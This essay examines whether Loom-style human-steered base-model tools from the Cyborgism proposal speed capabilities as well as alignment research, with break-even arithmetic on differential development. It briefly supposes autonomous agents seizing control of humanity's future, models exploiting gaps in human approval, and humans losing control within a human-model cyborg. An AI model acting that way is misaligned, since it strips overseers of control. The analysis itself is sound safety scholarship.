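# Do human-steered language model tools built for alignment research also speed up capabilities research?

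## What are human-steered simulator tools, and how could they help capabilities research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them safe as they grow more capable. Capabilities research aims to make the systems more powerful. Some alignment researchers want to speed up their work with language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In their approach, a person takes a raw model that only continues text, has it write several continuations of the same passage, and steers by choosing among them. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus describe this plan in *Cyborgism* (2023) and credit the name to Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture. Critics object that nothing limits such a tool to alignment research, so if it helps one person think about safety, it may help another train a stronger model.

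### Predicting text

A language model works on tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the n tokens so far (the context), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again.

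Suppose that after "The committee voted to", a model assigns a 30% probability to "approve", 20% to "reject", 8% to "postpone" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. One run might continue with "approve" and another with "postpone". That word affects everything generated after it, so two runs from the same opening can be about quite different things by the end of a page.

Developers get these probabilities through pre-training, in which the model practises predicting the next piece of books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has gone through only this phase a base model. It gives the example of a short office story, part of which the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, and David, who has quietly been seeking the same job, gives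 her a lukewarm one. Continuing a story like that requires some model of what each character wants and believes, which is why text prediction can produce something useful for thinking.

Training a model to predict text does not make it answer questions reliably. A document that opens with a question may continue with more questions or a bad forum reply. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten retells a case from janus in which a user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The second answer was better because the model was continuing a text about a clever machine rather than a text about a question.

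Turning a base model into a chat assistant is fairly simple. Software alternates the user's text with the model's, after a hidden opening passage that presents the exchange as a dialogue between a person and a helpful AI. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that relied on fourteen sample conversations. Developers then add post-training, which adjusts the model itself to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Shanahan and colleagues remark that this kind of training can also make a model less creative. Kees and janus go further, claiming that it often collapses abilities the base model had. Their evidence here is impressionistic. They write that anyone who spends time with both kinds of model will find that ChatGPT plays one limited character who answers in much the same way each time.

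Most users now interact only with a language model's trained assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes this assistant as the character through which most modern language models interact with people. Researchers who want help from AI mostly use such assistants or agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves, and only a small share use raw base models that they steer themselves.

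### Why "simulator"

Kees and janus call a base model a simulator, which they define as something that repeatedly predicts how a system's state will evolve and updates the state by sampling from that prediction. For a base model, the state is the text so far, much as a weather program's state is pressure and temperature. On this view, the people and scenes that appear in the text, called "simulacra", can have goals, but the simulator has none.

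Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the distinction between a simulator and the characters it simulates with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its earlier answers, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Each answer had narrowed a set of possible objects, and the model had not chosen one at the start. They conclude that the underlying simulator has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense", though they add that this starts to look moot once a simulated character can send email or otherwise act on the world.

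It is an open question how far the simulator picture holds for assistants built on top of base models. Marks and colleagues think it is a good working model of these assistants but are unsure how complete it is. On a rival view, the trained network has some agency beyond producing plausible text and merely wears the Assistant as a mask. This is less of a worry for a person who works with a base model in a text editor, since the output reaches the world only through that person.

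### A session in Loom

A language model samples each token at random, so any text it writes is one path through a tree of texts it could have written. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes models such as GPT-3 as "multiverse generators" and proposes this idea as a framework for people and models to write together. Loom, which janus built for GPT-3, shows the tree, while ordinary chat software shows one path.

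janus came to it through a text-adventure game called AI Dungeon, then the only public way to reach GPT-3. The first continuation that the model gave was usually far worse than what a few more tries would bring, and each retry took about fifteen seconds. Often two or three continuations deserved to go on, and the game had no means of keeping them all. janus first made a web app that ran many copies of the game at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side, and after getting direct access to GPT-3 wrote Loom.

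In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes starting a session with a passage that places the problem inside some document, such as a story, a comment thread, an instruction manual or a collection of quotations. janus then generates a batch of continuations, ranging from fewer than five on average to upwards of a hundred, depending on how soon a good enough one appears. janus picks one and may edit it, often by no more than half a sentence or a single word. Then janus chooses the next place to branch, usually within a paragraph, and generates again from there. janus calls this "manual iterative rejection sampling". The largest of janus's trees of continuations ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

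Simple arithmetic shows why generating many continuations and keeping the best can work. Suppose one continuation in twenty contains something worth keeping, and the draws are independent. A batch of five then has about a 23% chance of containing at least one good continuation (1 − 0.95⁵), and a batch of a hundred has about a 99% chance. Because the method depends on the best output, an erratic model that is occasionally brilliant suits it better than one that is consistently decent. Kees and janus make the same argument qualitatively when they defend the high variance of base models.

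A person can also steer the text by choosing among continuations. Ten successive picks from batches of five select one of 5¹⁰ paths, nearly ten million, without the person writing a word. But each pick carries little information, at most 2.3 bits from a batch of five and 6.6 from a batch of a hundred. This fits janus's report of being able to control any feature of the text, but only so many at once. Larger batches also take longer to read. A hundred continuations of a hundred words each add up to 10,000 words for one decision, which is presumably why the usual batch is small.

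socketteer's *loom*, the public code repository for the program, lists much the same operations: generate N children of a passage, edit any passage in place, move between siblings, save the whole tree as a file. It also warns that the code is unstable and poorly documented.

janus used GPT-3 to explore framings, name concepts, draft posts from outlines, and argue over ideas with simulated alignment researchers. janus says none of this was "massively directly helpful" to alignment research because the model was too weak, and that the benefit was instead a better understanding of how language models behave. This is one enthusiast's account of a model from 2020, and Kees and janus themselves call much of the evidence for the approach anecdotal.

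### Cyborgs, agents and the two kinds of research

The post defines an autonomous agent as an AI system that can usefully be described as having goals and that selects its actions to reach them with little human help. A "cyborg" is a person together with a model, where human preferences alone coordinate the thinking. Kees and janus contrast the cyborg with a genie, a system that takes an order and carries it out without further steering from the person. A person using Loom keeps steering, every paragraph or so.

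Kees and janus say that base models lack the goal-directedness, long-range coherence, accurate grasp of their real situation and reliability needed for independent work. Most developers try to fix these faults. Kees and janus would leave the model as it is and have the human supply what is missing, because each fix is also a step towards a powerful agent. The distinction between this approach and building an agent is less firm than it sounds, since they grant that the human and model together function as an agent and that nobody has yet formalised the intuitions about agency behind the distinction.

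The same concern shapes how Kees and janus define capabilities research, as "research which directly improves the capabilities of AI systems" and so brings more powerful autonomous agents nearer. They acknowledge in a footnote that people disagree about what this covers, and say that what matters is whether a piece of research shortens the time left to solve alignment, which can be hard to predict. For example, OpenAI's alignment plan at the time relied on automated research assistants, but Kees and janus think work on such assistants contributes directly to building agents, whatever its purpose.

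They don't formally define alignment research, but they describe it as wordier and more philosophical than capabilities research and often out of contact with reality, while capabilities research relies on experiments, quick feedback, and trial and error. They make exceptions for some alignment directions, including the study of models' internal workings. Their description fits the kind of alignment research janus was doing with Loom better than it fits the field as a whole.

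The stated aim of these tools is to "differentially accelerate" alignment, which means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work so that the protection is ready first. A tool that speeds up alignment research still fails at this if capabilities research gains more from it.

### Three routes of spillover

Spillover is any speed-up of capabilities research that comes from tools or know-how made for alignment. Suppose an alignment researcher opens Loom and writes the first lines of a seminar transcript in which the speakers discuss why models trained on human ratings tend to flatter their raters. She generates eight continuations. In one, a speaker proposes a test for flattery, which is an alignment idea: put the same question to the model twice, with the user's stated opinion reversed, and count how often its answer changes. In another, a speaker points out that raters disagree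 about many of the examples, and that training would need fewer steps without them. That would help anyone who builds models, for any purpose. Both ideas came from the same prompt, model and interface, and she keeps the flattery test because she works on alignment.

The most direct way these tools could help capabilities research is for capabilities researchers to use them. Given the same eight continuations, a capabilities researcher would keep the one containing a training trick. The socketteer repository is public and explains how to run Loom on Linux or a Mac, with a commercial model or one on the user's own machine. Kees and janus call dual use "the weakest link" in their thinking about risk. Their response relies partly on the differences between alignment and capabilities research and partly on limits on who gets the tools.

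Prompting techniques can also spread without the tool. If the researcher finds that a seminar transcript draws better ideas from the model than a direct question does, she can explain this in a sentence, and the technique works in any interface. It then improves what a model can do for whoever learns it. By janus's account, long sessions with GPT-3 led in 2020 to an understanding of chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, about two years before the technique became widely recognised. *Cyborgism* counts such knowledge as a benefit of the method because it gives alignment researchers a head start, but does not list its spread among the ways the plan could go wrong.

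The remaining route is for software to copy the human's choices. A saved Loom tree holds the continuations that the person passed over as well as the one she extended. Enough of these trees would make a training set for a program that predicts her picks. That program could then do the choosing, which would turn branching by hand into automated search. Kees and janus foresee the temptation to collect data on human steering and automate it, to save time and scale up the work, and they warn that without great care this slides into ordinary capabilities research. This could happen without any capabilities researcher opening Loom. The alignment team could automate its own tool for convenience, and would end up with a system doing the part of the work that the plan reserved for the human.

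## What did cyborgism's authors answer to the dual-use objection?

janus first answered the objection before *Cyborgism* came out. An earlier post by janus, *Simulators*, had introduced the view of base models as simulators, and readers in its comments wondered whether Conjecture was dropping theory in order to automate alignment research. janus replied that full automation was not the main plan, because it would be more dangerous and, in the short term, less useful. The plan was to let as much as possible pass between human researchers and their AI tools, and to have working alignment theorists build the tools or stay in close touch with the builders.

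### The exchange under *Simulators*

A commenter gave an example of how this could go wrong, in which the tools make research ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twice as fast in directions that lead to solutions. In principle that still helps, because researchers can rule out the dead ends quickly and spend the time they save on the rest. In practice, the commenter expected people to drift towards the fast directions, where they would look far more productive. Slow progress in a hard direction is difficult to tell from incompetence, even for the researcher making it, and fast progress looks like evidence that a direction is right.

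Without the tool, a hypothetical researcher with ten weeks spends five on a dead end and five on the direction that matters. The tool makes the dead-end work ten times faster and the useful work twice as fast. If she does the same dead-end work in half a week, she can spend the other nine and a half weeks on the useful direction and make nineteen weeks' worth of progress instead of five. If the quick results tempt her to spend nine weeks on the dead end, she makes only two weeks' worth. She would do better without the tool unless she spends at least two and a half weeks on the direction that matters.

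The commenter thought the bad case plausible because the useful directions may call for patterns of thought that are rare in the model's training text, where the model would help least. The commenter called all this speculation, but asked the designers of such tools for clear arguments that the bad case was unlikely. A closing list of possible harms put "boosting capabilities research" first, without explanation.

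janus called the concerns "extremely valid" but thought that nobody could supply such arguments, given how poorly anyone understands what makes research find the truth. Any method carries the same dangers, janus wrote, including advice such as posting work often to get feedback. AI makes them more explicit and more pressing. Instead, janus offered five principles:

1. Approach the work as a problem in epistemology, the study of how people come to know things. For example, find out what separates an idea that is good from one that only looks good, and which of the model's weaknesses come from the model rather than from the way people use it.
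2. Extend human thinking, and don't hand the thinking over or aim for impressive output. A person who takes part in every step can notice when the process goes wrong.
3. Keep feedback loops short, both between the person and the model and between the tool's users and its designers. janus expected to be one of the first users.
4. Don't reward the AI parts for winning human approval. People's judgements are only a stand-in for quality, and a system that optimises hard against a stand-in tends to exploit its gaps. For this reason, among others, janus planned to avoid training on human ratings except for comparison.
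5. Avoid producing or releasing infohazards, meaning information whose spread can do harm.

janus wrote at length about the first four and gave the infohazard principle one sentence, which put anything that risked accelerating capabilities under Conjecture's infohazard policy. That is a thin answer to the top item on the commenter's list. The other four principles would improve alignment research done with the tool, and they would improve capabilities research just as well. Short feedback loops and honest evaluation are good advice for anyone who trains models. So the reply leaves spillover to secrecy, and secrecy works only if somebody recognises the hazard before it gets out.

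janus was probably right that nobody could rule the harms out, but the commenter had asked for clear arguments, which is a lower bar than proof. The point that every method has these problems also proves less than it seems to. If a tool really does multiply the speed of research by two or ten, an ordinary risk grows with it.

### Avoiding agents

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus assume that one or more powerful autonomous agents will take control of the future away from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. Their plan is to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before then, without shortening the time left.

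Their first safeguard is therefore to build no agents. They extend this to "oracles", systems that only answer questions, which many people consider safer. A good oracle would have to break a question into parts, stay on topic over many steps, know the current state of the world and avoid mistakes. Agents need these abilities too, and base models lack them, so Kees and janus consider work on oracles similarly risky. They also argue that researchers who rely on agents would have only a short time to use them. Until agents have these abilities, they will be poor substitutes for human researchers, and by the time they are good enough to change alignment research, dangerous agents will be close.

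Kees and janus list three ways their plan could fail to help alignment more than it helps AI in general: the method might not work, it might improve AI systems directly, or capabilities researchers might adopt the tools.

The method might fail because the gains are small. Kees and janus think that doing the same kind of work somewhat faster would "only buy us so much", and they hope instead for kinds of thinking that nobody could do before. They also worry about spending years on tools that nobody finds useful.

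Kees and janus think that improving AI directly is dangerous because usefulness and agency are hard to separate. A more accurate Wikipedia would be more useful without being more of an agent, but ChatGPT is more useful than Wikipedia partly because it can do things by itself, such as summarising a subject. They compare the problem to aiming a missile. An engineer can improve its shape and the precision of its launch angle, but wind and vibration limit its accuracy unless an onboard computer corrects its course. That computer makes the missile much more useful and gives it a small amount of goal-directed behaviour. Kees and janus expect similar temptations at every stage of their own project, including the temptation to automate the human's choices. They suggest watching the grammar of plans for AI research as an exercise. When the AI is the subject of every verb, as it was in OpenAI's plan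 at the time, the planners are probably describing an agent.

This part of the answer is careful, but it covers only what the tools' designers do. It doesn't stop others from building agents, and the industry has since built them. The restraint is also incomplete, since janus would like to have custom models trained on a user's own interaction data and to train on human feedback collected during ordinary work. When a reader worried about optimising a model against human feedback, a commenter pointed out that two of the post's proposals involve doing so. Kees and janus had foreseen some of this, and a footnote to their idea of tuning models to individual users warns that it may turn into standard capabilities research.

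### The weakest link

Kees and janus worry most that capabilities researchers will use their tools. Their first response is that alignment research is done more in words and capabilities research more through experiments, so it might be possible to build tools that help alignment more.

Cyborgism then gives a reason to doubt this argument. Alignment research may be wordy because the field is immature and much of the work is poor, in which case good alignment research will eventually look like capabilities research. Cyborgism partly rejects this explanation, arguing that it gives capabilities researchers too much credit. Their mathematics often sketches an intuition, while their real progress comes from trying things until something works. But this weakens Cyborgism's own case, because if capabilities researchers have got so far with so little understanding, a tool that improved their thinking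 might help them a great deal.

So the difference between the fields doesn't show which one gains more. A tool for working with ideas might help alignment researchers most because they mostly work with ideas, or capabilities researchers most because they have neglected ideas so far. Kees and janus don't choose between these possibilities. They conclude that "a priori we should expect anything we do to likely have dual purpose applications", and turn from tool design to who gets the tools.

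Their mildest measures, which they call soft barriers, rule out public demonstrations of new tools and "plug and play" systems that work as soon as someone installs them. If those are too weak, they would keep significant parts of the work closed-source and restrict access. They also say they must be willing to abandon a line of work, or the whole project, whenever the risks seem too great.

In the same passage, they admit the main problem with the soft barriers. They expect a "strong inverse relationship" between how well the barriers hold and how much the tools speed up research. A tool that saves its user an hour a month can stay obscure because few people would bother to learn it, but one that doubles a researcher's output will attract attention without any demonstration, because colleagues will notice and ask how she did it.

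### What is left if the tools succeed

If cyborgism succeeds, the soft barrier most likely to remain is the difficulty of the skill. janus learned to control GPT-3 through about six months of intensive use, at first for hours every day, and much of that skill is tacit. But alignment researchers face the same barrier. A large AI company can let two employees spend half a year learning to steer a base model, and a small alignment group will find that harder.

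The comments under the post show how the barriers worked in practice. One reader who had tried Loom asked for a video of an expert using it, and the researcher janus replied with a video and a playlist (the reply also appears in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*). In the same reply, janus said that the open-source version was old and hard to use and that newer versions were proprietary or closed to the public, and invited anyone interested in them to send a message. Another reader searched for Bonsai, the version of Loom that Conjecture hosted, and could not find it. Access to the newer software was therefore somewhat restricted, but the invitation named no condition for getting it, and janus publicly shared a demonstration, though of a program that people could already download.

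Keeping the source code closed doesn't hide the idea behind Loom, which is simple. *Cyborgism* describes it in a few paragraphs, and janus's appendix explains how to use it. A competent programmer could build a basic version from that description. One commenter had already done something similar with git, a program for tracking versions of files. Closed source would better protect a later tool, which might contain something much harder to copy.

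Restricting access also limits the benefit to alignment research. Half of the plan is to train alignment researchers to use these tools. Every researcher who learns the method can pass it on, including at a new job, but the tools don't speed up the work of researchers who never learn it. If only its builders used a tool, very little would leak, but the gain for alignment would depend on a handful of people.

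Kees and janus write that they must be ready to stop the project if they "feel like the risks are too great", but they name no measurement that would trigger a shutdown. Being ready to stop would protect the world only if someone could see the harm in time. Spillover is hard to observe from outside, since a company that trains models better with a borrowed technique has no reason to announce where it got the technique. Stopping also wouldn't erase what people had already learned or bind other groups. In their conclusion, Kees and janus bring up the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who judges the risk most optimistically will take it, even if most of the others think it harmful.

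If the tools succeed, the remaining defence is that a small group has a head start for as long as the method stays within the group. janus calls this head start "alpha", the investors' word for an edge over the market, and claims that long practice with GPT-3 made it easier to anticipate later developments. The head start has some value, but how much depends on how long it lasts and what the group does with it, and neither Kees nor janus estimates that.

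"Cyborgism" doesn't argue that capabilities researchers would build such tools anyway, so that alignment researchers lose little by building them first. Perhaps that is because the argument would excuse almost anything. It would also have undercut the warning in "Cyborgism" about the unilateralist's curse, since every member of a group can say that somebody else was going to do it.

### The comments on dual use and on the size of the effect

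Several readers shared the worry. One accepted that augmenting a person with a passive model was no more of an alignment risk than any other technology, but wrote that the real concern was the section on dual use. The thread then turned to what becoming a cyborg would mean for the person, and nobody discussed dual use further. Another reader liked the plan's emphasis on speeding up alignment in particular, because a main risk of any augmentation is that it speeds up everything and does no net good. A third, who recommended the post to the whole forum, said only that human-steered models might "maybe even differentially advantage alignment research".

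The most sceptical commenter said they would be "very surprised" if cyborgism raised research rates by even 50%, because the person is the slowest part of the process and limits its speed. The commenter therefore expected agents to beat human-steered tools. Someone replied that this was probably true in the end, but that people should still build whatever keeps humans involved for as long as possible.

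If the sceptic is right, there is also less to fear from spillover. A capabilities researcher using Loom has the same human bottleneck as an alignment researcher using it, and once agents are better, a company that wants speed has little reason to use Loom at all. But the same reasoning removes most of the benefit, since the plan's appeal depended on unprecedented kinds of thinking rather than a modest boost to ordinary work. It is hard to argue that the tools are too weak to help capabilities research but strong enough to matter for alignment, unless there is a reason the effect would differ between the two fields.

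Another commenter found the sceptic's bottleneck reassuring. If a person combined with a model came to pursue bad goals, they could not suddenly improve without limit, so the limit on usefulness is "also a limit on damage". The commenter had a rogue cyborg in mind, not help for AI companies, and the argument only partly applies to the latter. It covers a capabilities researcher who uses the tool by hand. It doesn't cover know-how about prompting, which other people can put into software that needs no human at each step, and it stops applying once a program replaces the person's choices.

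### Does the human alone steer?

Kees and janus define a cyborg as steered only by its human. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control over the cyborg they become part of. A commenter in the same thread said that the person could be in control, the machine part could be, or the result could be something in between, and that only the first seemed likely to be aligned well enough. Another reader expected the failure to look less like a struggle between the two and more like new goals that neither part started with.

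Kees (Nicholas Kees Dupuis, according to his AI Alignment Forum profile) told Krueger he agreed that the question was important. He said the whole point was to work out how to make systems in which the human stays fully in control, so finding a way to tell whether the human is in control was critical. Sole human control is therefore a goal of the research, although the definition reads as though the cyborg already had it.

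The longest criticism on this point came from a reader who was enthusiastic about the plan and expected it to strengthen human agency for a decade or more. But the reader called the claim that the human does the steering false when "stated unconditionally", because steering also happens within the text the model writes. Characters in that text sometimes pursue goals, and the training data already gives everything the model writes human values of some kind. The reader argued that the claim that cyborgism favours alignment over capabilities depends on getting this right.

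janus's own experience supports the criticism. While playing with GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, janus came across a character who interrupted a fight scene to explain how the story's reality was woven, and who mentioned a "Loom Space". janus branched the story and had another character ask about it. In one of the branches below that question, the model produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", with interface ideas and principles for the operator. janus had selected for a revelation about something resembling the problem at hand, and had neither chosen nor expected that it would be a manual. Getting janus's account of the tool right therefore means giving the model some of the credit for it. janus insists that none of this could have happened without the selecting, and that is probably true as well. With so few bits of choice per page, both the person and the model have to contribute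 a great deal.

As models become useful enough to matter for alignment research, people may do less of the steering. After working with the base version of GPT-4, janus reported that often all four of four continuations were technically correct and insightful, a large improvement on the GPT-3.5 base model. But GPT-4 was harder to redirect. Once it had inferred something from the prompt, adding contradictory evidence to the text often failed to change its direction, and janus sometimes couldn't get outcomes that the model seemed able to produce. These are janus's impressions, drawn mostly from chat messages.

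If the model supplies part of the direction, an alignment researcher may get ideas she wasn't looking for, and some of them may help capabilities. Better human control would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't prevent deliberate use for capabilities research, because a tool that follows its user perfectly will follow any researcher. The enthusiastic reader who questioned the human's steering is right that control matters. But the differential claim also requires that the right people use the tool, so the argument again depends on the barriers.

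### Later work

Kees has since moved towards tools for groups. In July 2024 he and Sofia Vanhanen published *Pantheon Interface*, which LessWrong lists under the tag *Cyborgism*. They went on to found Mosaic Labs, where they are developing Nexus, a discussion platform for improving how groups reason. Kees says he wants to bring insights from collective deliberation and digital democracy to AI-facilitated group dialogue, and he invites contact from anyone interested in that or in AI for better reasoning more broadly. Such a platform would be useful to any group that reasons together, including a team that trains models, and it has no obvious place for the restricted community of alignment researchers that *Cyborgism* relied on.

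## How much more must alignment gain than capabilities for a tool to be worth building?

Kees and janus want their tools to help alignment more than capabilities, but they don't say how much more would be enough. Simple arithmetic gives a first answer, though it changes depending on what kind of work alignment still needs.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that nobody could reliably ban a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should try to hold back the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines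 and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

Bostrom called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security, except when the work is done by countries "we identify as responsible", because it would increase their lead over potential enemies. He also remarked that our influence depends on who "we" are, which matters a great deal when "we" are a few alignment researchers.

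It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom recommended pursuing "intelligence augmentation", a category that would include a tool like Loom, and even superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's map of the arguments in his 2014 book, lists slower development of superintelligence and slower cognitive enhancement among the policies to weigh. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives other examples, such as a missile shield, which protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first. He doubts that protective technology is a well enough defined category to be useful, and advises continually re-evaluating each line of work and getting independent opinions.

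A research tool is easier to analyse than a missile shield, since its good and bad effects both come from making research faster.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose that alignment needs A more years of work at today's pace and that dangerous AI is C years away. A tool multiplies the pace of alignment research by a and the pace of capabilities research by c. Alignment then takes A/a years, and dangerous AI arrives after C/c years. Alignment is ready in time only if A/a is no larger than C/c, which is the same as

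a/c ≥ A/C.

If A = 30 and C = 20, the tool must speed up alignment at least 1.5 times as much as it speeds up capabilities. These numbers are illustrative.

| Tool | a | c | a/c | Alignment ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | year 30 | year 20 | 67% |
| Modest, slightly favours alignment | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.09 | year 25 | year 18.2 | 73% |
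| Strong, helps both equally | 2 | 2 | 1 | year 15 | year 10 | 67% |
| Strong, mostly helps alignment | 2 | 1.2 | 1.67 | year 15 | year 16.7 | all of it |

The modest tool cuts the gap between the two dates from 10 years to about 7, but alignment is still late. The tool that helps both equally cuts the gap to 5 years, but just as much alignment work is undone when dangerous AI arrives as without the tool. The gap in years can therefore overstate how much a tool helps.

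The last column avoids that mistake by comparing progress at the moment of danger. Readers argued for this comparison in 2013, in the comments on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* asks whether a slower economy would help people build "Friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe and beneficial, before someone builds AI that isn't. One commenter answered that a slowdown "merely delays" whichever outcome was coming if it leaves the proportions of work unchanged. By the same reasoning, a tool that speeds everything up equally only makes that outcome arrive sooner.

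The gap in years would still matter if governments or companies could hold dangerous AI back for a while. They would have to do so for 10 years without a tool, but only 5 with the tool that doubles both speeds. In that case, even a tool with no bias towards alignment would help.

Whether A is larger than C is a judgement. A question posted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a paper on how growth affects the risk of catastrophe, credits Wei Dai with arguing that it is, because safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and people currently put less effort into it. On this argument, slower growth gives alignment useful extra time. If A were smaller than C, alignment would already be on course to finish first, and a tool that sped up capabilities more than alignment could reverse that. For example, with A = 18 and C = 20, a tool with a = 1.1 and c = 1.3 makes alignment ready in year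 16.4, after dangerous AI arrives in year 15.4.

Nobody knows A/C, so the ratio of 1.5 shouldn't be treated as the threshold for building a tool. Someone who thinks A/C is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 3 would give alignment a 20% chance of being ready in time without a tool, 24% with the modest tool, and 47% with the strong tool that mostly helps alignment. On this simple model, any tool for which a is greater than c improves the odds, though the modest one improves them very little.

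### Work that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects the defence that research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such research does more harm than good, because years of alignment work are not interchangeable.

In his toy model, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Four people could finish these in 25 years, but adding more people wouldn't make it faster, because each step in a piece builds on the one before.

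Now suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is 26 years away, so alignment can finish with a year to spare. A research project then immediately completes all 900 of the parallel person-years, but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI now arrives in year 24, a year before the long pieces are finished, even though the project did 90% of the alignment work, counted in person-years, and moved capabilities less than 8% of the way to AGI. Soares calls the two lost years "a death sentence".

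The single factor a doesn't capture this problem. In Soares's model, alignment finishes when its slowest part does, so speeding up the parallel part doesn't make it finish sooner. Only the speed-up of sequential thinking, s, matters for alignment, so the test becomes 25/s ≤ 26/c. If a tool doesn't change the speed of sequential thinking (s = 1), it can speed up capabilities by at most 4% without making alignment late.

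Soares says his real view is more complicated than the toy model. He counts work as more sequential when it depends on a theoretical understanding of minds or on finding the right concepts, and as more parallel when many people can do it by observing how existing models behave. He also thinks fields often develop around subtly wrong concepts, which last until a new generation learns the technical methods while still young enough to see the problem differently. Yudkowsky's 2013 essay raises a similar worry, that safe AI needed a long chain of insights, while people could build unsafe AI by combining many pieces and using more computing power.

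Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that if the economy grows without many more people, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several, each starting from scratch. Grace argued that for the person doing the work, this is "like slowing down time". Her example was everyday conveniences such as robotic cars, which leave researchers more hours for research.

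The reply applies even better to a tool that speeds up thinking. If the tool lets one person work through a chain of ideas 1.25 times as fast, the 25-year pieces take 20 years, and AGI could arrive six years earlier without alignment being late. If it speeds up sequential alignment work and capabilities equally, alignment keeps its narrow lead in Soares's model. So a tool that only lets more people make routine observations doesn't escape his objection, but one that shortens the longest chain of thought at least about as much as it shortens the time to AGI does.

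Janus used Loom for the right kind of work, exploring framings and naming concepts, but the tool would also have to speed up the slow steps of that work. Suppose a third of a 25-year chain is spent finding and wording ideas, and the rest understanding, checking and discarding them. A tool that doubles the speed of only the first part shortens the chain to about 21 years, so s is only 1.2. And if progress has to wait for a new generation of researchers to grow up, a faster way to write and branch text won't help much.

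Other readers questioned the division into sequential and parallel work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that would otherwise proceed in sequence. A reader of Soares's argument asked whether building AGI also has sequential parts. If it does, research that speeds up only the parallel parts of both fields wouldn't bring AGI much nearer. The reader guessed that Soares thinks little sequential work remains in capabilities research, and his argument seems to depend on that assumption. Without it, many tools would bring AGI forward by less than he fears.

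### Treaties and institutions

Some protective work takes calendar time that faster thinking can't shorten much. Governments have to negotiate and ratify treaties, inspectorates have to hire and train people, and rivals have to learn to trust the results. Work that needs T years is ready in time only if T ≤ C/c. This condition doesn't depend on a, so any speed-up of capabilities leaves less time for such work, even when alignment gains just as much or more.

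In the example with C = 20, suppose a treaty with working inspections needs 18 years. The tool with a = 2 and c = 1.2, which looked like a success in the table, brings dangerous AI forward to year 16.7. Alignment research is finished by then, but the treaty comes more than a year too late. A tool with a = c = 1.2 makes the treaty too late by the same amount, although it leaves the proportion of alignment work done unchanged.

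How bad this is depends on whether alignment research alone is enough. A reader of Soares's argument doubted that it is, because other companies and countries will keep training models and may not adopt anyone's alignment methods. If that is right, the world won't be safe until it has both the treaty and the finished research.

Some of this preparation is still at an early stage. In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark (2026) reports policy proposals for the automation of AI research. They include developing verification technology faster so that countries can check each other's AI activity, improving the state's capacity to understand automated research, and extending the American lead to give the United States time to manage the risks. Clark also describes a statement, signed by senior people at several AI companies, that asks the US government to support an international effort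 to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development, so those tools were evidently not ready.

Better software may help engineers design monitoring devices for verification sooner, and more money would help too. But making the devices, installing them in data centres and getting rival governments to accept the readings would still take years. A research tool that also speeds up capabilities can therefore speed up part of this preparation while leaving less time for all of it.

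### Does alignment get easier close to the danger?

So far the calculation treats a year of alignment work as equally productive whenever it happens. Soares imagines an "uncharacteristically conscientious" capabilities researcher who disagrees. This researcher argues that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an advanced artificial mind to study. Once one is close, researchers will have something to experiment on, the best scientists will take an interest, and funding will grow. Reaching that point sooner, and being willing to pause just before building one, might then help alignment overall.

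If alignment work is three times as productive in the last four years before dangerous AI, the 20 years in the example count as 28 (16 ordinary years plus 12), and the ratio a tool needs to break even falls from 1.5 to about 1.07. The modest tool's ratio of 1.09 is then high enough. This assumes that the tool shortens those four years by the same proportion as the earlier 16. A tool that becomes much more useful to capabilities researchers near the end would shorten the last four years more.

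Soares replies that the late burst of effort would be the wrong kind of work. Many talented newcomers would add parallel labour, but he expects only a few years for sequential labour once early AGI exists. He also doubts that anyone would pause at the brink, since several groups may make the same discovery at about the same time, researchers tend to publish their insights, and computer security is poor.

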